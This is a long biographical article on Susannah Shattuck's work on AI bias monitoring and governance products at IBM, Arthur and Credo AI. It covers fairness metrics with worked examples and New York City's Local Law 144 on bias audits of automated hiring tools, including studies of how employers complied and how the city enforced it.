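# Susannah Shattuck: a career in AI monitoring and governance products

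## Education, IBM Watson and bias monitoring, up to 2019

Susannah Shattuck is a product manager in artificial intelligence (AI) governance, the policies, reviews, records and controls by which an organisation decides how to build, buy and use AI. According to her online career profile on The Org, she worked on bias monitoring at IBM, later became head of product at the governance software company Credo AI, and now works at Google.

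### Education and early work

Shattuck comes from Boston and graduated from Yale University in 2013. Humanity in Action, a non-profit that runs fellowships on human rights and democracy, says she studied history and fine art, while The Org lists media and communications. Shattuck was a Humanity in Action fellow in France the year she graduated, so its version is probably more accurate. She later took an MBA at Stanford Graduate School of Business, though neither profile gives the year. At one point Humanity in Action listed her as a candidate for both an MBA and a master's in public policy. *Susannah Shattuck*, a speaker biography from the conference organiser Data Council, lists the MBA but not the public policy degree.

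Her first job after Yale was in marketing at Prezi, a Hungarian start-up that makes presentation software, which she joined in May 2013. In December 2015, when Indezine published an interview with her in *2015 Prezi Awards* (2015), she was Prezi's content marketing manager and ran its annual design competition, which had drawn more than 5,500 nominations that year. The Org also lists a job there as product marketing manager.

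While at Prezi, Shattuck wrote *City in Flux* (2015), a long essay on what technology companies were doing to San Francisco. She talked to people at five companies, four of them in a district where the city had offered tax breaks to attract business. She described the industry's volunteering schemes and large donations as well as its campaigns against local regulation, and concluded that there was "a profound lack of accountability" for the city's housing and cost-of-living troubles. In one scene, pupils from a local school come to Prezi's office to learn its software, and some cannot log in to the laptops their school district has lent them. In the epilogue, Shattuck complains that technology workers would not discuss their employers' community programmes on the record. The essay is not about AI, but it shows an interest in how companies answer for their effects on other people, some years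 before she worked on products for that purpose.

Shattuck had moved to IBM by 2019. Humanity in Action's biography, in a version marked as updated in May 2019, still places her at Prezi, so it is not a reliable guide to dates. At IBM she first worked on the implementations team for Watson, the company's brand for its AI products. Implementation means getting a supplier's product to work inside a customer's business. Data Council traces her interest in governance to this period, when she "saw firsthand all of the things that can go wrong" in developing machine learning systems. Its account is a short biography of the kind that speakers or their employers usually supply, and it doesn't identify any customer, project or failure.

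### Why companies monitor models in use

A machine learning model learns its rules from patterns in past data, and a company normally tests it before release. Three problems can still arise, or first become apparent, after release.

KuppingerCole, a firm of technology analysts, defines model drift as change in real-world inputs that makes a model's predictions worse. For instance, a lender might train a model on applications from years of low interest rates, and the model might then misjudge people who apply after rates rise. Because the software still runs normally, the lender may not notice for months unless it checks the model's results.

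Outcomes can also differ between groups of people. Jeff Welser, a laboratory director at IBM Research, said in SiliconANGLE's *IBM rolls out new platform to address bias in AI decision making* (2018) that a company may not realise that a very large data set is slightly skewed towards one gender. The skew then passes into the model's decisions, and people can see it only by comparing results between groups.

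People affected by automated decisions may also want reasons for them. IBM's *AIシステムにおける透明性と信頼の構築* (2019), a Japanese technical article on transparency and trust in AI systems, cited the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a source of a right to an explanation of such decisions. It added that engineers who cannot explain an abnormal result will struggle to repair the system that produced it. The article also described a system whose owner reworked it to make its judgements fairer, but stopped using it after deciding that nobody could guarantee fairness in every case.

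### Watson OpenScale

OpenScale, IBM's product for monitoring AI models, connects to models that a company already uses, whether or not IBM made them. At launch, IBM (2018) listed support for models built with common open-source tools such as TensorFlow and scikit-learn, and for models running on Amazon's and Microsoft's services as well as its own. OpenScale logs every prediction and model version, checks running models for bias, and explains individual decisions to business staff with no training in data science.

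IBM's launch announcement promised technology that would prevent bias automatically, but its material for developers described a more limited feature. When OpenScale detects bias, it builds a second, "de-biased" model that runs beside the original and gives users a preview of the fairer results to expect. The original model stays in place, so a customer's decisions don't change unless the customer acts on the preview.

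An analyst brief by Howard and Howard (2019), of the research firm Bloor, shows an example of the dashboard users saw, with three accuracy alerts and six bias alerts. One model, for "driver performance", was performing badly and producing unfair outcomes. The accuracy and bias checks are separate, so a model can pass one and fail the other. Drift detection came later. AIwire's *IBM Announces New Watson AI, IBM Cloud Capabilities, Customers* (2019) reported it as a new function in October 2019.

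The launch drew little public attention, according to TechTarget's *IBM Watson OpenScale*, but IBM featured the product prominently at its February 2019 conference. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG was using OpenScale to support its own tool for overseeing AI models. KPMG's Swaminathan Chandrasekaran, who had worked on Watson engineering at IBM until the year before, said that OpenScale made it easier to set up automatic monitoring, but acknowledged that some areas were "not natural to OpenScale" and that KPMG had to work around them. His account is useful, though he was a former IBM employee working for one of its business partners.

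Sources disagree about when OpenScale appeared. Hellard, in *IBM to snuff out AI bias with updated Watson OpenScale*, gives September 2018. But IBM introduced the platform, then called AI OpenScale, on 15 October 2018 and promised it for later that year. SiliconANGLE reported its general release on 14 December. The September date may come from an earlier IBM product, a tool for inspecting AI software for unintended bias, which IBM announced on 19 September and Vanian (2018) described in *IBM Debuts Tools to Help Prevent Bias In Artificial Intelligence*. December is the best date for OpenScale's launch, and it fits Shattuck's phrase "late last year".

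### Recommended bias monitors

That phrase opens *Making Monitoring AI Bias a Little Easier*, the IBM blog post in which Shattuck, by then offering manager (IBM's title for a product manager) for OpenScale, announced a new feature. The post ends with the job title and no name, but IBM's author page lists it under Shattuck, and the trade press quoted it as hers. It is undated, but DevClass covered it the following day in an article that also mentioned the collapse of Google's external advisory council on AI, which Google dissolved in early April 2019. The post therefore dates from April 2019 or later that year.

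The feature dealt with one step in setting up a bias monitor, which is software that tracks whether a model in use gives different outcomes to different groups. Until then, users had to decide for themselves which of a model's inputs to watch. If a data scientist did not think to include marital status, the software would not point out the omission.

OpenScale's recommended bias monitors feature first searched the model for known protected attributes, which are personal characteristics covered by discrimination law. The initial list was sex, ethnicity, marital status and age. When the software found one, it recommended a monitor. It then proposed monitored values, the groups that might be at a disadvantage, and a reference value, the group to compare them with. In IBM's example for sex, "Female" and "Non-Binary" were the monitored values and "Male" was the reference. (DevClass and Computer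 Weekly's *IBM opens wider aperture on Watson OpenScale AI bias* both quote "Woman" where the post now has "Female", so IBM seems to have corrected it after publication.) Users could change any of these proposals in a configuration panel. Shattuck added that IBM was working with Promontory, its regulatory compliance subsidiary, to add the characteristics mentioned most often in data regulation.

The feature was modest, in effect a checklist with sensible defaults. Shattuck presented it as a way to save time and avoid oversights. The post does not explain how the software recognised a protected attribute or how often it missed one. Hellard, DevClass and Computer Weekly worked from the announcement, and none reported a test of the feature or a customer's experience with it.

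### The disparate impact ratio

Shattuck's post gives no formula for comparing the groups. A common one is the disparate impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by a comparison group's rate:

disparate impact ratio = favourable rate in the monitored group ÷ favourable rate in the reference group

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a lender's model approves 60 of 100 women and 80 of 100 men. The ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb from American employment practice, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, is a reason to look closer. This lender falls below that threshold and would have needed to approve 64 women to reach it.

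The ratio is unstable when there are few applicants. If the model had approved six of ten women and eight of ten men, the ratio would again be 0.75, but approving one more woman would raise it to 0.875. A monitor that checks a small lender's decisions daily could therefore raise and clear the same alert repeatedly without any change in the model.

The ratio also doesn't show what causes a gap. Suppose the lender's model approves 90% of applications for small loans and 40% of applications for large ones, regardless of the applicant's sex, and that 40 of the 100 women and 80 of the 100 men want small loans. The model then approves 36 + 24 = 60 women and 72 + 8 = 80 men, so the ratio is again 0.75. A model that marked women down directly could produce the same ratio. The two cases call for different remedies, and somebody has to examine the applications to tell them apart. In the first case,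 the lender would still have to justify treating large loans so differently.

The calculation also requires knowing which group each person belongs to. In slides for software developers, IBM (2019) warned against deleting sex and ethnicity from the data to avoid bias. The bias can survive through other inputs that correlate with the deleted ones, and monitoring becomes impossible. Recommended bias monitors also depended on this data, because the software looked for attributes "present in a model". A company without the data can estimate group membership, from first names for example, but mistakes in the estimate hide part of the gap between groups. If the invented lender guessed sex wrongly for 15 of every 100 applicants in each group, it would count 63 approvals per 100 applicants it classed as women and 77 per 100 it classed as men. The ratio would be 0.82, so the lender would pass.

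Someone must also set the threshold and choose the groups to compare before the software calculates anything. A lender with a ratio of 0.75 fails at a threshold of 0.80 but passes at 0.70, and the software cannot determine which threshold is right. Choosing groups is harder for age or ethnicity than the example of sex suggests. In a later paper on auditing AI systems, IBM wrote that there was no consensus on how to put legal standards into practice, that laws and proposals differed over which characteristics to cover, and that auditors and developers would have to decide how to group the values within each characteristic. Default settings save work, but they also determine some of these choices for users who never open the configuration panel.

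### The regulatory argument, and OpenScale since

Shattuck's case for the feature rested partly on regulation. As regulators began "to turn a sharper eye on algorithmic bias", she wrote, it was becoming more important for organisations to know how their models were performing and whether they were treating some groups unfairly. She did not name a law or a regulator, or claim that organisations had a duty to measure bias. The next sentence of her post invited readers to try OpenScale for free, but her argument was reasonable. IBM had already said that OpenScale's logs could help with GDPR compliance, and Hellard noted that a British government advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, had just begun an inquiry into bias in algorithmic decisions with the Cabinet Office's Race Disparity Unit.

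IBM has continued to offer OpenScale since Shattuck left. Customers can install it on its own to evaluate machine learning models, as IBM's *Watson OpenScale* explains, or as part of a larger product, watsonx.governance. The larger product combines OpenScale with AI Factsheets, which records facts about each model over its life, and with the model risk features of IBM's OpenPages software. It also adds tools for governing generative AI. On IBM's cloud service, the newer name has largely replaced the old one, and IBM's *watsonx.governance* describes the service in almost the same words as the OpenScale documentation. OpenScale's chief architect is now chief technology officer of watsonx.governance, according to IBM's *Manish Bhide*.

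## From Arthur to Credo AI, and checks during development, to 2022

### X and Arthur

After IBM, Shattuck worked at X (formerly Google X), the experimental laboratory of Google's parent company, and at Arthur, a start-up that sells software for monitoring machine learning models. Her biographies give no dates for either job. X probably came before Arthur, because Credo AI's biography lists Arthur, then X, then IBM, and Shattuck lists them in the opposite order in her slides for a 2022 talk, *Building "Responsible AI"*. The biography says that she built AI products at X but does not name them.

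She was director of product at Arthur, according to The Org, and worked on model monitoring. Arthur sold much the same kind of product as IBM's OpenScale. One of the people building Arthur's product told the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that good ready-made monitoring tools had not existed, so teams either built partial ones themselves or had none.

Arthur's *Product Update* (November 2020) describes a new version of its bias monitor. Customers set it up much as they did IBM's, but it could also track attributes that the model did not use as inputs, and combine attributes to define smaller groups. For example, a lender might approve 60% of younger men, 80% of older men, 80% of younger women and 60% of older women, with equal numbers in each group. Separate checks on sex and age would show no difference, because men, women, younger applicants and older applicants all have a 70%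 approval rate, even though older women are approved at three-quarters of the rate for older men. The announcement does not mention Shattuck, who may not have joined Arthur by then.

### Credo AI

Navrina Singh founded Credo AI in 2020, after almost 20 years building products at companies including Microsoft and Qualcomm. In *Credo AI Founder Navrina Singh on Responsible AI*, an interview by the venture capital firm Madrona, she traced the idea to an earlier job running a robotics team. Watching robots work beside people in a factory made her think about safety, and she came to believe that software needed similar oversight, with compliance and policy staff involved as well as engineers.

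The company sells a software platform, which launched in April 2022 (AIwire, 2022). A customer picks the requirements for a particular use of AI from laws, standards or its own rules. It then tests the models and data against those requirements and reviews how its staff developed the system. The platform converts the results into documents that non-engineers can read. TechTarget's *AI risk management puts ML code data science in context* describes risk and compliance scores, dashboards, audit trails and a record of who reviewed each system.

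Singh (2023), in *Written Statement of Navrina Singh*, told a United States Senate forum that Credo AI's customers ranged from the world's 2,000 largest companies to small and medium-sized firms. She had told Madrona that financial services, insurance and human resources were the strongest sectors, with uses such as fraud detection and credit decisions. Technology companies used the platform for facial and speech recognition systems. All of this comes from the founder, who named no customers in either place.

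Shattuck was head of product by 15 September 2021. That day she, Singh and two colleagues signed a comment to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, which was planning a framework for managing AI risk. Their comment, Credo AI (2021), distinguished governance from machine learning operations (MLOps), the tools that engineers use to develop, release and monitor models. MLOps suppliers had begun to advertise governance features, but these served engineers. Shattuck and her colleagues argued that governance also had to involve people from compliance, ethics and business.

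Shattuck, Doria and Aldana later gave a clearer reason for the distinction in *What everyone is getting wrong about AI Governance* (2024). A company might use GPT-4 to search its internal documents, while a hospital might use it to help doctors with diagnoses. The model is the same but the risks are very different, and a tool that tracks only models will miss this important difference. The argument is good, and it also set Credo AI's product apart from its competitors', including the kind of monitoring software Shattuck had worked on at IBM and Arthur.

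### Checks at every stage

Many organisations had published ethical principles for AI by this time. In January, Shattuck (2022) wrote in *Our Predictions for Ethical AI in 2022* that very few had put them into practice at scale, and blamed weak regulatory pressure, a lack of standards and immature tools. Her talk that year at the Data Council conference in Austin was about how product teams could apply these principles.

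Responsible AI, in the talk, has six tenets: fairness, transparency, safety and security, privacy, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Shattuck then divided the development of a machine learning system into seven stages, which are idea, design, data, training, validation, deployment and monitoring. One slide shows a single "check-in" with a question mark. The next two replace it with check-ins throughout the process and name them:

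- a use case review, which examines what the system is for
- agreement on the responsible AI requirements
- dataset assessments
- model assessments
- a risk and compliance review
- model cards (short documents on a model's purpose, tests and limits) and other disclosures
- ongoing audits.

The slides contain no case study or figures to show that repeated checks work better than one review, but the reasoning is easy to follow. If a lender finds just before release that its training data contains too few women, it has to collect more data, retrain the model and test it again. A dataset assessment would have found the problem before training. Kang also taught fairness as an activity for the whole development cycle in *Fairness*, slides for a 2022 university course.

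For the design stage, Shattuck told teams to identify everyone the system would affect, including people who never use it. A credit model, for example, affects loan applicants, though it is the lender's staff who use it. She advised teams to do proper user research and to invite affected groups to help design the system. She also told them to find out which rules apply and to write a plan for measuring and reducing the harms they expect.

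Shattuck advised teams to test data for fairness and privacy before testing models. Such tests can catch proxies, such as a postcode that reveals ethnicity. She also advised teams to record their decisions as they made them, and to reject unsuitable types of model at the start. If the law requires explanations, a team should avoid a "black box", a model whose reasoning people cannot follow. In *What Is AI Governance and Why Should You Care?*, Shattuck (2022) gave the example of an American bank, which must be able to tell credit applicants why it refused them and so cannot choose a model on accuracy alone. Her advice against black boxes may be too strict in some cases. OpenScale and similar products generate explanations for complex models' results after they are produced, and a team would need to ask its lawyers whether those explanations are good enough.

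After release, teams should track fairness as well as accuracy and drift, run regular stress tests and audits, and act on feedback from the people affected. They should also decide in advance who will fix a failure and how. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI*, Shattuck (2022) gave examples of remedies. Engineers might retrain a model on more balanced data, and the company might give people a way to report errors or challenge a decision.

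For help in agreeing on requirements, the talk recommended the open-source toolkit Aequitas, standards from bodies such as NIST, and Credo AI's own product. Speakers from software companies often recommend their own products, but this is a reason for some caution. Dixon's *Risky Analysis*, a World Privacy Forum report on AI governance tools, treats conflicts of interest as a problem for the field to address.

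### Choosing a model with a fairness floor

The objective function, the score that training tries to improve, normally rewards accurate predictions. In the talk, Shattuck told teams to include responsible AI measures in this score and to look for the best-performing model that meets their requirements.

Suppose a lender has three candidate models and requires a disparate impact ratio of at least 0.80, with men as the reference group.

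| Model | Accuracy | Women approved, per 100 | Men approved, per 100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 48 | 80 | 0.60 |
| B | 89% | 63 | 75 | 0.84 |
| C | 86% | 70 | 72 | 0.97 |

The floor rules out A, and the lender takes B because it is more accurate than C. Because of the floor, the lender makes 200 more mistakes over 10,000 applications than it would with A. With a floor of 0.90, it would have to take C, which makes 300 more mistakes than B.

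Including fairness in the training score does not guarantee a minimum level of fairness. The lender could subtract a penalty from each model's accuracy in proportion to how far its ratio falls short of 1. If the penalty is 10 percentage points for a shortfall of a full 1.0, B wins with 87.4 against 87.0 for A. If it is 5 points, A wins with 89.0 against 88.2, even though its ratio is only 0.60. A team with a firm limit therefore needs to check that limit separately, whatever the training score includes.

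### When fairness measures conflict

The example assumes that the ratio of approval rates is the right measure. There are others, and a model generally cannot satisfy all of them when the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 80 of the men and 50 of the women would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those 130 people, but its ratio would be 50 / 80 = 0.625, so it would fail the lender's test. If the lender instead approved 65 people from each group, it would refuse at least 15 men who would repay and lend to at least 15 women who would not.

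Now take a more realistic model, which approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. It approves 72 + 4 = 76 men and 45 + 10 = 55 women. Its error rates are the same for men and women, which is one reasonable definition of fairness. But about 5% of the approved men default, compared with 18% of the approved women, so an approval is a less reliable prediction for women. The reason is clear from the formula for the share of approved borrowers who repay:

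share who repay = (t × b) ÷ (t × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the group's base rate, t is the approval rate among people who would repay, and f is the approval rate among people who would not. If t and f are the same for both groups but b differs, the shares must differ too, unless the lender never approves a bad loan (f = 0). The lender could apply a stricter standard to women until their default rate matched the men's, but it would then refuse more women who would have repaid.

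Better engineering can reduce the errors, but somebody still has to choose the measure. The base rates may result from past unfairness, such as unfair pay, and a lender cannot determine from statistics whether it should correct for that.

The slides list two measures that can produce this conflict, disparate impact and equal opportunity difference, but do not mention the conflict itself. Equal opportunity difference is the gap between groups in the share of deserving applicants whom the model approves. The realistic model above has an equal opportunity difference of zero, which is a perfect score, but its disparate impact ratio of 0.72 is a fail.

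Shattuck discussed the choice of measure in her post that November. She wrote that a company might want a hiring system to select men and women at similar rates, but that this goal would be meaningless for a system that detects breast cancer, which should instead be equally accurate for each group. The contrast is a good one, but a company would still have to choose which kind of accuracy to equalize. If a system catches 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people in both sexes, a much larger share of its alarms will be false for men, because breast cancer is much rarer in men.

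For harder cases, she said that technical staff, who know what they can measure, must work with people who understand the business, ethical and legal context. She added that somebody has to explain the results, since a lawyer or manager may not know what a ratio of 0.82 means. This is a sensible way to keep an engineer from settling the question alone by accepting a default setting. If the company also involves affected groups, as the talk advised, the people harmed by the errors can give their views.

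It doesn't tell them what to do if they disagree. A risk manager may care most about defaults and a lawyer about the approval ratio, while an applicant who would have repaid cares about wrongful refusals. Credo AI's comment to NIST was more candid about this than the talk. Its signatories accepted that power within an organisation and personal preferences affect the choice of measures, and wanted individuals to be accountable for such decisions. The talk's slides include the question of who will fix a failure, but not who has the final say on what counts as fair.

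### Credo AI Lens

The talk ended with Credo AI Lens, the company's free assessment software for data scientists. Credo AI described it as a gateway to tests that the open-source community had already created. Users could run it in the notebooks where they analysed data, or as an automatic step each time they changed a model.

At the time, according to the slides, Lens could measure fairness in models that make yes-or-no decisions, compare a model's performance across groups, and search datasets for proxies and for differences between groups. For language models, it could measure toxicity, profanity and verbosity. Singh (2022) told a congressional committee that the standards a model had to meet came from the paid platform, which connected to Lens and used its results to produce governance documents. A team could use Lens alone, but would have to choose its own measures and thresholds.

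Credo AI no longer maintains Lens. Puletti (2023), in *Credo AI Lens*, a post on the company's blog, promoted it as the "ultimate" framework of its kind. A few months later, on 3 May 2023, the company published the last of Lens's 24 releases, according to RepositoryStats' *credo-ai / credoai_lens*. Ecosyste.ms' *Lens by Credo AI*, a directory entry, dates the last change to the code to 13 June 2024 and reproduces a notice that the project has ended. It also shows that only 47 users had bookmarked the project on GitHub, which hosts it, though that is a poor guide to how many people used it. The code is still available under an open-source licence, but anyone who adopts it now will have to maintain it themselves.

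## New York's hiring audit law, from 2022

In January 2022, Shattuck blamed weak regulatory pressure for the slow progress of responsible AI. New York City had just passed Local Law 144 of 2021, which forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. No other jurisdiction had required such audits of commercial AI systems. Credo AI built the law's requirements into its software, and Shattuck spoke about them in three public webinars.

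### What employers must do

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote its detailed rules. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify candidates. It applies only if the employer considers nothing but the tool's result, gives that result more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other evidence such as a recruiter's judgement.

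The law covers tools used for early screening and promotions as well as for the final hiring choice. According to DCWP's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), it does not cover tools that search a bank of CVs or invite people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. The law applies only if the job is at a New York office at least part of the time or, if fully remote, is associated with one.

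The auditor cannot work for the employer or the tool's vendor, hold a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, sell or use the tool. Audits normally use records of real applicants. If there are too few, the auditor may use test data but must explain why. DCWP does not let auditors estimate an applicant's sex or race, so auditors leave out applicants who did not state theirs and report how many they left out.

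Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, with the source of the data and the number of applicants, selection rate and ratio for each group. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process "if available", but employers do not have to provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates the rule when it describes a right to opt out. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

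The law took effect on 1 January 2023, while DCWP was still rewriting its rules after objections from employers, software developers and campaigners. The department postponed enforcement to 15 April. When it adopted the final rules that month, it postponed enforcement again, to 5 July, as Mintz's *NYC Issues Final Rules for AI-Based Workplace Decision-Making Tools* (2023) reported.

### Combined groups and the missing pass mark

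The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, the disparate impact ratio with the group that has the highest selection rate as the reference group. The rules require this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. As with the lender's checks on sex and age, the combined figures can show gaps that don't appear in the separate ones. The table shows an invented audit with 100 applicants in each of four groups.

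| Group | Selected, per 100 | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 50 | 1.00 |
| White women | 30 | 0.60 |
| Black men | 30 | 0.60 |
| Black women | 50 | 1.00 |

The tool selects 80 of the 200 applicants of each sex and of each race, so the ratios by sex and by race are both 1.0. The ratio of 30 / 50 = 0.6 for white women and Black men appears only when sex and race are combined.

The employer in this example would have to publish the 0.6 ratio but could keep using the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio and, according to DCWP's guide, does not require any specific action based on an audit's results. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and 0.6 is well below the federal four-fifths rule of thumb. DCWP's rules include a sample audit of a "culture fit" score in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33.

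An auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In another of DCWP's sample audits, the only combined group with a ratio below 0.8 is Native American women, at 0.789. They are 17 of the 2,571 applicants, or 0.7%, so the auditor could leave that ratio out. There is a good reason for the exemption, since one selection can change a small group's ratio considerably. Selecting one more of the 17 women would raise theirs to 0.90. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

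### Shattuck's webinars and Credo AI's comments

Shattuck was the only person to speak at all three of Credo AI's webinars on the law. *NYC Bias Audit*, held on 1 December 2022, outlined the law, the organisations it applied to and the steps they could take. The other speakers were Singh and Merve Hickok, research director at the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

The next, also under Credo AI's *NYC Bias Audit* title, was on 14 December and covered how employers and software vendors could work together on an audit. Shattuck appeared with Sam Shaddox of SeekOut and Frida Polli of Pymetrics, which both sell hiring software. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the employer often rents the tool and may need the vendor's help to get the data.

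Nine days later, DCWP published a second draft of its rules, which spelled out the separate calculations for combined groups and tightened the definition of an independent auditor. Credo AI's *AI Bias Audit* (2023) covered these changes on 26 January, three days after the public hearing on them. Hickok spoke again, joined by Shea Brown, head of the auditing firm BABL AI, and Ehrik Aldana of Credo AI. The listings for the three events give subjects and speakers but no statements by Shattuck, so they are evidence of her public role but not her opinion of the law.

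Credo AI (2022) sent comments on the law to DCWP on 6 June, signed by Singh alone. The company welcomed the law but objected that it did not define a bias audit or make clear whether a company could audit itself. It warned that auditors who wrote their own rules would have a conflict of interest, and that a simple four-fifths test would not protect candidates any further. It also asked the city to add disability, age and sexual orientation, and to require summaries that candidates could understand.

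The final rules settled some of these points by prescribing the calculations, barring internal auditors and listing what a summary must contain. But they did not add the other characteristics, and the ratios they require are close to the simple test that Credo AI had criticised.

### From a law to a policy pack

Credo AI's letter also described its policy packs, the ready-made sets of requirements and evidence requests that customers choose from on its platform. The table illustrates how software might divide up Local Law 144 and which decisions people would still make.

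| Legal requirement | Evidence the software can request | Decision for a person |
|---|---|---|
| The law covers the tool | How recruiters use its output | Whether the output outweighs every other criterion |
| Independent audit within a year | Audit date, auditor's interests | Whether the auditor is independent |
| Ratios for single and combined groups | Applicants and selections in each group | Whether there is enough data, and whether to omit small groups |
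| Public summary | Web link, results, date of first use | Whether candidates can find it easily |
| Notice to candidates | Text and date of the notice | Whether to offer an alternative process |

Software is useful here because it can calculate every ratio the same way each year, reject an audit that lacks combined groups, and warn an employer before its audit expires. The decisions in the last column are harder to automate, and the first of them determines whether the employer needs an audit.

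*Credo AI Policy Packs* (2024), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, describes one customer, a start-up that matched job candidates with employers. The start-up used the Local Law 144 pack to test its system and produce a bias audit. Credo AI's staff then reviewed the assessment report, pointed out gaps and recommended ways to reduce bias. The start-up reportedly complied fully with the law within two months and could reuse the process for other laws.

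The entry does not name the start-up or its auditor and gives no ratios, so it is weak evidence that the product made hiring fairer. "Full compliance" is also a loose description, because a vendor can commission an audit of its own tool, but each employer must still publish a summary and notify candidates. An employer that has already used the tool must also contribute its own data to a shared audit before relying on that audit.

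The entry gives more detail about the start-up's data, which included candidates' self-reported sex and race. Many organisations lack this information. Self-reported data is generally accurate, but some people withhold it for fear of discrimination, and those who answer may not be typical.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

The first large check on employers came four months after enforcement began. For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time.

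These numbers are low, but they don't measure how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use an automated tool, or might use one in a way the law does not cover. For example, two employers could buy the same CV-scoring software. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions and gives experience and an interview 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 30% and the interview 40%, so it does not need one as long as the score never overrules other evidence. Outsiders cannot see these weights, so they cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit has broken the law, a situation Wright and colleagues called "null compliance".

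Other explanations are that an employer did not know about the law, was looking for an auditor, or chose to keep a completed audit private. Notices are even harder to count, because employers may send them by email and the students did not submit applications. The sample also came mainly from employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops, restaurants or warehouses.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. This was lawful, but it did not help applicants in other cities.

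The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them. A year of daily fines at the maximum rate would cost $547,500, while a low ratio could help an applicant or a federal agency bring a more expensive discrimination case. One employer had removed an audit with low ratios before the study began, though the researchers did not learn why.

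Interviews with auditors support this suspicion. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Several auditors described clients who had paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. Interviewees also reported great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. The researchers concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered themselves exempt. Some of the researchers had taken part in the public consultation on the rules, so they were not neutral, but the employers' replies to the Cornell survey fit their conclusion.

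In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined a larger collection of 116 audits in 44 reports, all they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. The city keeps no central collection, and the search took hundreds of hours. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old results.

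Gerchick and colleagues also found that missing data could often hide a ratio below four-fifths. For example, a tool might select 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and also select 10 of 50 people who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the tool would have selected 55 of 150 women, and the ratio would fall to 0.73. The rules require a count of applicants with missing data but not this calculation.

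They also criticised the measure for scoring tools. The audits use a "scoring rate", which is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the ratio is 1.0. But an employer that interviews only the top 20 people might interview 15 men and five women, a ratio of 0.33.

Compliance software could help with some of these problems by keeping every past audit, testing how much the missing data might matter, and calculating ratios at the cut-off the employer actually uses. It could also record who decided that a tool was exempt and why, so that an inspector could check the decision later. These features go beyond the legal minimum, so a customer that only wants to meet the minimum has little reason to pay for them. The software also can't help if an employer decides it is exempt and never uses it.

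### Enforcement and changes in 2026

In a report of 2 December 2025, the State Comptroller, New York's public auditor, called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline (2026). The low count is weak evidence of how employers behaved, because the complaints system worked badly. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, 75% never reached DCWP.

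DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as audit quality and auditor independence. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP took the companies from research by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and that all of them had published audits. The review therefore missed employers that had published none.

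DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread breaches and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. But it declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. Of the recommended changes, that was the most likely to reach employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt.

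DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, may take a different approach. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, reports that DCWP now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, though much of the alert concerns prices and subscriptions. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described Levine's strategy as enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, and a bill from May would create an office to take complaints about AI.

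The federal government is moving in the opposite direction. In 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that federal guidelines on disparate impact, which could make employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent, were unconstitutional. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, also plans to rescind parts of its employee selection guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, reported a target date of November 2026 but no final rule. New York's ratios would remain because the city's rules define them separately, but employers would have less federal guidance on how to interpret a low ratio.

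Another proposal, made by the EEOC (2026) in July, would abolish the workforce report from which New York takes the audits' sex and race categories. If that happens, DCWP may have to define the categories itself, and suppliers such as Credo AI would have to update their policy packs to match.

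## Generative AI, the EU AI Act and a reported move to Google, 2023 to 2026

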